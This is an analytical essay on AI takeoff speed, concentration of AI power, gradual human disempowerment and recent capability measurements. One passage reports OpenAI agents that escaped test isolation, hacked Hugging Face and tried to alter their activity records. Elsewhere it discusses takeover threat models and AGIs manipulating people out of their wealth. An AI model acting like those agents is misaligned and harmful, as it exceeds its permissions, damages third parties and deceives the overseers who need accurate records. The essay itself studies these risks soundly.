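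Kokotajlo argued that one project can pull ahead of the others without innovating faster than all of them combined, which many people think it would have to do. In his simple model, each project can use its own secret inventions and everything that others publish. Suppose nine projects each make 10 inventions a year and publish them all, while a tenth makes 12 and publishes none. The nine together make 90 a year, far more than the tenth. But after five years, the tenth can use 510 inventions, and each of the others can use only 450. If new inventions make further inventing easier, the gap grows faster.

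Kokotajlo thought a project could keep such secrets for long enough. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to build its own atomic bomb. He expected secrets to leak about as slowly as they do now even if research became much faster, because people would still work in the same kinds of companies and governments. He also noted that DeepMind, then a leading AI company, was losing about a billion dollars a year, so a rich parent company could pay for years of secrecy.

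One of his figures is too high. In his main story, the leader's advantage shrinks from a year to six months by the middle of the transition, and he equates those six months with a lead of 15 to 150 years in the Industrial Revolution. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months corresponds to only 5 to 50 years. The danger therefore remains only in the faster part of his range, where progress is at least 60 times as fast and the lead reaches the 30 years he considered decisive.

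The other projects might form a coalition. If the nine in the example shared their inventions only with one another, they would have 450 after five years and the leader would have 60. Kokotajlo replied that such a coalition would be harder to run than a trade embargo. He thought AI research depended mostly on a few talented people talking face to face, and a coalition could not easily stop all of them from telling the leader what they knew. He added that a successful coalition might itself gain a decisive advantage. That would matter less for integration if its members remained independent enough to check one another, but he expected a few people to control it.

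Readers of the post raised a different problem. A project that refuses to sell its inventions gives up the income from them, while its competitors reinvest theirs. If total spending on AI doubled every year, a project with a fixed budget that started with 8% of the total would have 1% after three years. Kokotajlo accepted that such a project's lead might shrink along with its share of the funding. But he suggested that a government could tax the whole booming economy to fund a secret project, which would never have to sell anything.

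This version is the most worrying for integration, because the state that broke the balance would also make and enforce the law. Antitrust rules can restrain a company that hoards its inventions, but they offer little protection from a state that does so deliberately. Other states could respond by starting their own projects, and the outcome would then depend on how far behind they were when they noticed.

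### When does a soft takeoff turn hard?

Slow progress can also end suddenly. Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote that cutting the share of AI development that needs human insight from 50% to 1% could make development 99 times faster. They referred to Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a computer gains when only part of its work speeds up. If the machines' part takes no time at all, the rule gives:

Speed compared with all-human development = 1 / human share of the work

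This gives a speed of 2 for a human share of 50% and 100 for a share of 1%, so going from 50% to 1% multiplies the speed by 50, not 99. The published figure probably compares the 1% share with all-human development, which has a speed of 1, since going from 1 to 100 is an increase of 99.

The machines' part would also take some time. If AI systems did their share 50 times as fast as people, the acceleration would be smaller:

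| Human share of the work | Speed if the AI part takes no time | Speed if AI works 50 times as fast as people |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | about 2 |
| 10% | 10 | about 8.5 |
| 1% | 100 | about 34 |
| 0% | no limit | 50 |

These corrections make the number less reliable, but the warning still holds. Suppose developers automate another tenth of the original work every year. After five years, development is about twice as fast, and legislators may reasonably think they have time. After nine years, it is about 8.5 times as fast, and in the tenth year it rises to 50 times the original speed. Automation might not proceed so evenly, since the last human tasks are probably the hardest to replace, and chip factories take time to build no matter who designs them. But a legislature that extrapolated from the first five years would be badly unprepared for the tenth.

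A long soft phase can even make the hard phase worse. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that it could leave more AGIs spread throughout the economy, which would make a later takeoff harder to contain. Having many independent AIs helps law enforcement as long as none can outgrow the rest. But if a discovery lets any AI improve very quickly, each one is another place where the takeoff could start.

### Does competition wear down good behaviour?

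Many competing AIs could threaten humans even if none of them took over. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention the argument that a soft takeoff might be just as bad as a hard one, because AGIs with the fewest scruples about human values could win the competition.

How soon this happens depends on growth. Suppose 99% of all AI wealth belongs to AIs that spend some of their income on people, and that this makes their wealth grow 5% more slowly than that of ruthless AIs, which own the other 1%. The ruthless AIs catch up after their wealth has doubled about 133 times. This takes about 2,000 years in an economy that doubles every 15 years, and about 11 years in one that doubles every month. Slow growth does protect humans here, but only temporarily.

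Law can remove much of the competitive pressure on AIs to be selfish. If every AI has to pay the same tax to support humans, a generous AI no longer falls behind a selfish one. This works only while governments can collect the tax, and only if AIs that pay for honest tax inspectors don't fall behind AIs that evade them. Integration can also work if AIs lack most scruples, as long as they have the ones that stop them from cheating when they are unlikely to be caught.

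### Losing everything without being robbed

Humans could also lose their place in the economy without anyone breaking the law. Britain's working horses lost their jobs gradually. Their number fell by about 2% a year between 1901 and 1924, while many competing firms sold engines. Nobody planned the decline, and it didn't require a single firm to dominate the market.

Owning property might not save humans from a similar decline. Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed out that AGIs could harm people while respecting every property right, for example by selling them addictive substances or manipulating them into bad decisions. A long series of voluntary trades might leave humans with almost nothing. If a person made one trade a week and lost an average of 1% of their wealth on each, they would have 59% left after a year and about 0.5% after ten. AGIs that understood human psychology might also spread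 values that shifted power to themselves, and people would then approve of trades that made them poorer.

The law already limits such trades. Courts can cancel a contract based on fraud, and trustees can look after money for people who would waste it. To protect all of humanity, judges would have to recognise manipulation that the victims missed, and the trustees would have to be AI systems able to match the sellers. Those systems would need to serve human interests reliably, so this part of integration depends on at least some success in designing safe AI.

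Bostrom considered the economics of such a world in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*. Grace summarised the first part in *Superintelligence 17*. Bostrom assumed that cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, that regulation is light and that property rights are strong, which is close to what Hanson wanted. Wages then fall to about the cost of the substitutes, perhaps too little for a human to live on. Owners of capital receive all the income and become very rich. People without capital depend on charity or redistribution.

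Redistribution is hard to sustain if every new being receives a share from a common pool, because the groups that reproduce fastest will grow until each share is very small. Software can copy itself much faster than humans can have children, so this could happen soon. Bostrom noted that society could avoid this by making parents provide for their offspring out of their own wealth.

A reader of Grace's summary saw the same problem in politics. Many people believe that everyone should have a vote, that almost everyone may reproduce, and that nobody should be able to buy an election. These beliefs conflict once money can buy new voters. A million digital citizens who doubled in number every month would outnumber eight billion humans in about 13 months. Another reader expected people to respond by refusing to treat digital minds as persons. That would protect human votes but draw the line between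 humans and AIs that Grace feared.

In a talk that Grace quoted, the economist Tyler Cowen said that smart machines would always complement somebody's work. He expected people who were good at working with machines to become very wealthy and pay others well for personal services. Past machines have complemented human work, but Grace found it hard to see how anyone could earn more than a machine costs to run once the machine could do everything a person could.

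Grace was more optimistic about people who own capital. In *Superintelligence 18*, she discussed Bostrom's suggestion that most humans might end up too poor to afford the advanced technology around them. She thought humans would do quite well if they had some capital, did not multiply too much, and did not have too much of their property stolen or "artfully" manoeuvred away from them, and she did not consider those risks very large. One writer she quoted had proposed that the government make sure everyone had some capital by buying each citizen a varied portfolio of shares at 18 and barring them from selling it for a time. A longer ban would also make it harder for a clever AI to talk them out of their shares.

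People who keep all their property may still lose their importance. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares today's owners to the landed gentry before the Industrial Revolution. Industrialists started with much less wealth, but they built factories and supply chains that earned far more than land and were much easier to expand. If landowners begin with 100 units of wealth growing by 1% a year, and industrialists begin with 1 unit growing by 6%, then after a century the landowners have 270 units and the industrialists have 339. The landowners have kept all their land and are 2.7 times as rich, but their share of the two groups' combined wealth has fallen from 99% to 44%.

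Landowners who bought shares in factories could have avoided much of this, and humans could likewise invest in the new AI economy. But AI-run firms that paid for their own expansion might have no reason to sell shares to humans.

Jan Kulveit and five co-authors turned such worries into a general argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They reasoned that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over these roles, the institutions have less reason to do what humans want. This can happen without any AI planning a takeover, even if each replacement is lawful and seems sensible at the time. Losses in one area can also worsen losses in another. Companies that earn their money without human workers can use it to influence politics, which may make it harder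 for voters to use government to recover what they lost in the economy.

Sotala and Yampolskiy had made part of this argument a decade earlier, when they warned that society might hand AGIs more and more decisions until it could no longer replace them. This gradual handover is especially troubling for integration because each step might be a contract that both sides signed freely. A balance of power among AIs would not prevent it. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue for several AI powers rather than one. Their argument may hold for a violent seizure of power, but AI powers that checked one another perfectly could all stop needing people.

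The argument is weaker against Hanson's version of integration than against a plan that relies on wages. Companies would still have reason to serve people who owned a tenth of the world, even without employing any of them. Humans would lose their influence as customers only if their property also shrank to almost nothing, or if AI systems rewrote the law that protected it.

*Liberalism Forever* (2026) is more optimistic about gradual change, based on industrial history. Karl Marx saw real dangers in early capitalism, including low wages and concentrated wealth, and concluded that it would end in crisis. Yet wages are now far higher than in his time, inequality is lower and more people share political power. The paper argues that property rights and freedom of contract made industrial growth possible, and that liberal institutions then steered industrial countries away from the worst outcomes.

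This is good evidence that a forecaster can identify a harmful trend and still fail to foresee how institutions will respond to it. It is weaker evidence about an economy that no longer needs human work. Factory owners in Marx's time had to bargain with workers because strikes stopped the factories. People who live on dividends can't strike, so they would have to secure their property and their votes while governments and companies still depended on them.

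## Is AI power in fact growing gradually and staying evenly spread?

How long people have to secure their property depends on how fast AI is improving and how far ahead the leading project is. In 2008 nobody could measure either. By late 2026 several organisations were tracking both, mainly by running standard tests on models that AI companies had released.

### How far ahead are the leaders?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It used the index to find the top-scoring model on each day after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to hold the lead between then and June 2026, and their median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

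A new leading model doesn't always mean a new leading company, so this quick turnover may overstate how close the race is. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its o1 then led for another 98, which kept OpenAI on top for more than six months. Epoch also counts any higher score as a new lead, even if the difference is within the margin of error, so a stricter count would find fewer and longer leads.

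The scores give a better idea of the gaps. These are the best models from nine companies in Epoch's data for June 2026:

| Company | Best model | Released in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April | 161.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June | 161.0 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February | 155.1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April | 154.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | May | 153.2 |
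| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | June | 152.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | April | 151.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April | 149.7 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | April | 148.9 |

OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level, about 6 points ahead of Google. Scores have recently risen by roughly 15 points a year, so that lead equals about five months of progress. The scores are imprecise, however. Epoch's range for GPT-5.5 Pro is 158 to 170, and its range for Gemini 3.1 Pro is 153 to 163.

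The same two companies led later rankings. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third on a separate index. In mid-November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores on Epoch AI's index (*Our latest work*). Two nearly equal leaders can check each other, but they could also agree on a joint plan more easily than nine could.

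### Can everyone else catch up?

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone with enough computers can run a copy. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that, since January, the best of these open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or about 8 points. It had earlier estimated the gap at three months and 7 points.

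The lag between open-weight and closed models depends on the test. In June, the blogger yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that on the Artificial Analysis index, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. On Epoch's index, GLM-5.2 scored slightly below Gemini 3 Pro, which was seven months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at 6 to 7 months for cyber skills, as of October 2026, and about 7 months for a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Cyber skills matter more for integration than average performance does, because an AI could use them to seize other people's computers.

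In 2008, Yudkowsky expected that rivals would have trouble translating one AI's improvements into their own systems. Open weights remove that obstacle because a rival can copy the whole model, but it still needs the chips to run it.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimated how much work those chips could do. More than 20 people wrote the paper, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They reckoned that OpenAI alone could generate about 10^13 tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that a day of research takes an AI about 500,000 tokens. If AI systems reached expert level and cost no more to run than today's, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers:

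10^13 / 500,000 = 20 million

The true figure could be ten times higher or lower. A rival with the same model and a tenth of the chips would have 2 million.

Computing power is spread very unevenly, at least in training. Epoch estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that DeepSeek used about 10^25 to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which came out nine months later and scored higher with about a fiftieth of the computing. Epoch calls its Grok 4 figure speculative, but even a much smaller ratio would mean that a latecomer can make up for a shortage of chips with better methods. Making up for a shortage is harder when the chips are needed to run millions of AI workers.

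The world's stock of AI chips is also growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to a figure quoted in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). This growth preserves the balance of power only if several companies share in it. Cunningham and colleagues could find almost no public data on how AI companies divide their computing between running AI researchers and other uses.

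### Why might the real lead be larger?

All these rankings date a model from its release, but companies use new models internally first. Suppose one company releases each model as soon as it is ready, while another keeps its best model private for six months. If their released models have equal scores, the second company is six months ahead. In Epoch's data, one Google DeepMind system, the AI co-mathematician, is marked as unreleased and has no score.

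A company also has more reason to keep a model private once it is good at AI research, since releasing it would help competitors too. The gaps between companies' private models could therefore grow while their public models stay close in ability. Chan and colleagues warn that much of AI research could become automated without outsiders noticing, and they want governments to require companies to report this automation.

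Counting companies can also lead us to underestimate how readily many AI systems act together. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to alter the records of what they had done. The agents belonged to one company, so the case does not show that rival AIs would conspire. But Grace's argument relies on plotters finding it hard to organise, and these agents organised even though their developer had tried to keep them apart.

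### How fast is AI improving?

Progress sped up in 2024 and has been fairly steady since, at least in released models. Epoch AI found that the top score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around when companies started building reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

The top score rose by 11.3 points between the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and the release of GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 16 points a year. No released model had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by mid-June 2026, and extending the period to that date lowers the rate to about 13 points a year.

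Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, looked like a break from this trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a commentary on Anthropic's own estimates of the index, uses Anthropic's graph to estimate a gain of about 8 points in the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The apparent size of the break depends on which model starts the new trend. Growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the trend starts at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it starts at Opus 4.6. This is weak evidence of a lasting change, because moving the starting point by one model more than doubles the new slope.

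METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, instead measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. At first, the horizon doubled about every seven months. Chan and colleagues put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts it at roughly four.

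METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was "at least" 16 hours, because it had too few longer tasks to measure beyond that. The trend could have sped up or slowed down since then without METR knowing. If the horizon was 16 hours in April 2026, it must double five more times to reach 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work. That would happen in July 2027 if it doubles every three months, in December 2027 if it doubles every four, and in March 2029 if it doubles every seven.

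Long horizons on test problems do not guarantee good work elsewhere. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two with the highest index scores, on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

A leader's advantage is 2^(lead / doubling time), so a four-month lead makes the leader twice as capable when capability doubles every four months. If capability means task length, the best closed models can handle tasks twice as long as the best open-weight models can.

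This does not make the leader twice as powerful. The size of its lead depends partly on the unit of measurement. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that multiplying the computing used in training by about 2.7 raises the index by 6.5 points, so the 8-point gap between closed and open-weight models corresponds to a 3.4-fold difference in training computing. A company's power also depends on its chips, money, staff and relations with governments, which these tests don't measure. And a small gain can matter a great deal if it lets a model break into systems that the previous one could not.

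### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The pace could change if AI systems take over the work of improving AI. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI did by itself, with only broad human oversight, grew from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Anthropic measured this second share itself, using its own models as raters, so an independent count might differ.

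The effect on speed is probably less dramatic than these figures sound. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at the same pace as before, the rule for partly automated work gives an overall speed only 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times the original. How fast AI's share of the work is growing matters more than its current level. If the rise from 1% to 26% in about five months continued, there would soon be few tasks left to hold the rest back.

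Cunningham and colleagues asked when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in computing power or human staff. Their condition has three parts, which together determine how much further progress each point on Epoch's index brings:

1. One more point raises the effective amount of research by a fraction *x*.
2. An increase of *x* in research raises the efficiency of AI software by about the same fraction, because both have roughly tripled each year.
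3. An increase of *x* in efficiency raises the index by about 6.5 × *x* points.

Progress accelerates by itself if each point leads to more than one further point:

6.5 × *x* > 1, which means *x* > about 15%

Nobody has measured *x* directly. Cunningham and colleagues estimated it roughly from Anthropic's survey of its engineers, who thought Claude made them about four times as productive. Early in 2025 the benefit was not clearly above zero, and Anthropic's best model has gained 16 points since then. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which implies that each point brings about 0.6 of another and that acceleration would fade. They think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, but they also think *x* is rising.

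The margin is smaller than it looks because the threshold depends on the second step. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that a 1% increase in research raises software efficiency by between 1.2% and 1.9%, depending on the field. At 1.2%, the threshold for *x* is about 13%. At 1.9%, it is about 8%, which the rough estimate of 9% would already exceed. These estimates measure research differently, so the comparison only indicates how uncertain the answer is.

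Researchers also disagree about how much faster staff must work to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that this would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. It expects a 40-fold gain to far more than double the pace, and guesses that staff working about five times as fast would be enough to double it. If that guess is right, a true fourfold gain would nearly double the pace. The steady index suggests that the real gain was smaller than the engineers thought, or that its effects had not yet reached released models.

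Even a real acceleration might stall or be limited to a few skills. If training an AI involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI researchers make one of them need almost none, the total falls by about half and then stops falling until somebody improves the other. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also think AI could improve quickly at tasks with easily checked answers, such as programming and mathematics, and much more slowly elsewhere. A narrow acceleration could still be dangerous, because an AI that could break into any computer would threaten property rights even if it could not run a factory.

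In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors listed several ways an acceleration could fizzle out. They did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and wrote that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

### What could happen once AI does most of the research?

A steady trend during partial automation is weak evidence about what comes after full automation. Chan and colleagues considered a case in which AI does all the research and its computing power stays fixed. They assumed that software improvements have recently doubled training efficiency every 4.5 months. Using average estimates of the returns to research, they calculated that each further doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before.

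| Doublings since full automation | Months passed | Speed of progress compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | about 10 | about 2.2 times |
| 6 | about 15 | about 5 times |
| 9 | about 17 | about 11 times |

Most of the acceleration comes in the second year, so a constant four-month lead becomes a much larger gap in capability. When full automation begins, the leader is about 1.9 times as capable as a rival four months behind. If the rival follows the same path four months later, the leader is about 24 times as capable by month 17. At that point, nine such rivals combined could no longer restrain it.

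The calculation leaves out most of what could slow progress. Research needs computing power for experiments as well as for running the AI researchers, and the largest training runs can take three months or more. Useful data may run short, and some tasks may resist automation. The returns are also uncertain. Chan and colleagues give three estimates, for different fields of AI research, and for two of them the plausible range includes values at which progress would slow down.

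*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) says AI can speed up its own research by doing more kinds of research tasks or by using less computing for the tasks it already does. Using less computing cannot sustain an acceleration alone, because the tasks that only people can do eventually limit overall progress. Companies would therefore need to publish both the share of tasks that AI can do and how much computing each one takes, but the field has no agreed measure of research automation.

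The length of each round of improvement also matters, as it did for Yudkowsky's chain reaction. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that growing towards infinity in a finite time is harder than recent economic models suggest. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. If each round needs a three-month training run, an AI gets only four rounds a year, however clever it is, unless it finds a way to improve without a new run.

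Chan and colleagues' conclusion about power resembles the old case against integration. They write that checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others", and that an intelligence explosion "could render such checks moot". A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. They add that the spread of technology could preserve some checks, and that AI might become superhuman at narrow tasks long before it became superhuman in general, which would give society more time.

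### Which side of the 2008 debate does this support?

Hanson and Yudkowsky have both kept their main conclusions. Hanson still thought a sudden takeover unlikely when he proposed liability for foom in 2023. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that everyone will die if any group builds a superintelligence with present methods, whether or not that group is far ahead of the others.

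Yudkowsky and Hanson had already disagreed in 2017 about what DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero showed. The program learned Go by playing against itself for three days, without studying any human games, and then beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his view, because a simple general method had outdone centuries of human knowledge. Hanson thought that a leap in one narrow skill was weak evidence about general intelligence.

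Later progress supports Yudkowsky on that point. Today's leading models learn from data by general methods, and nobody had to enter common sense by hand, as Lenat tried to do with Cyc. Hanson's 2019 estimate that human-level AI was at least a century away also looks much too long. But the evidence so far favours Hanson on locality, since no small team has gone from obscurity to dominance in a week. Several companies have stayed within months of one another for years, others copy their advances, and all depend on outside investors and chip makers.

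This evidence does not yet refute Yudkowsky, who expected an AI to improve for some years before reaching a critical point. Both forecasts allow for a long period of gradual, shared progress. They differ on what happens once AI does most of the research, and no company has reached that stage.

Christiano, who defended gradual takeoff after Hanson did, has become more worried. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term". He said this when announcing that he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit. His warning is consistent with his earlier forecast, because even a gradual takeoff eventually reaches a point where people can lose control.
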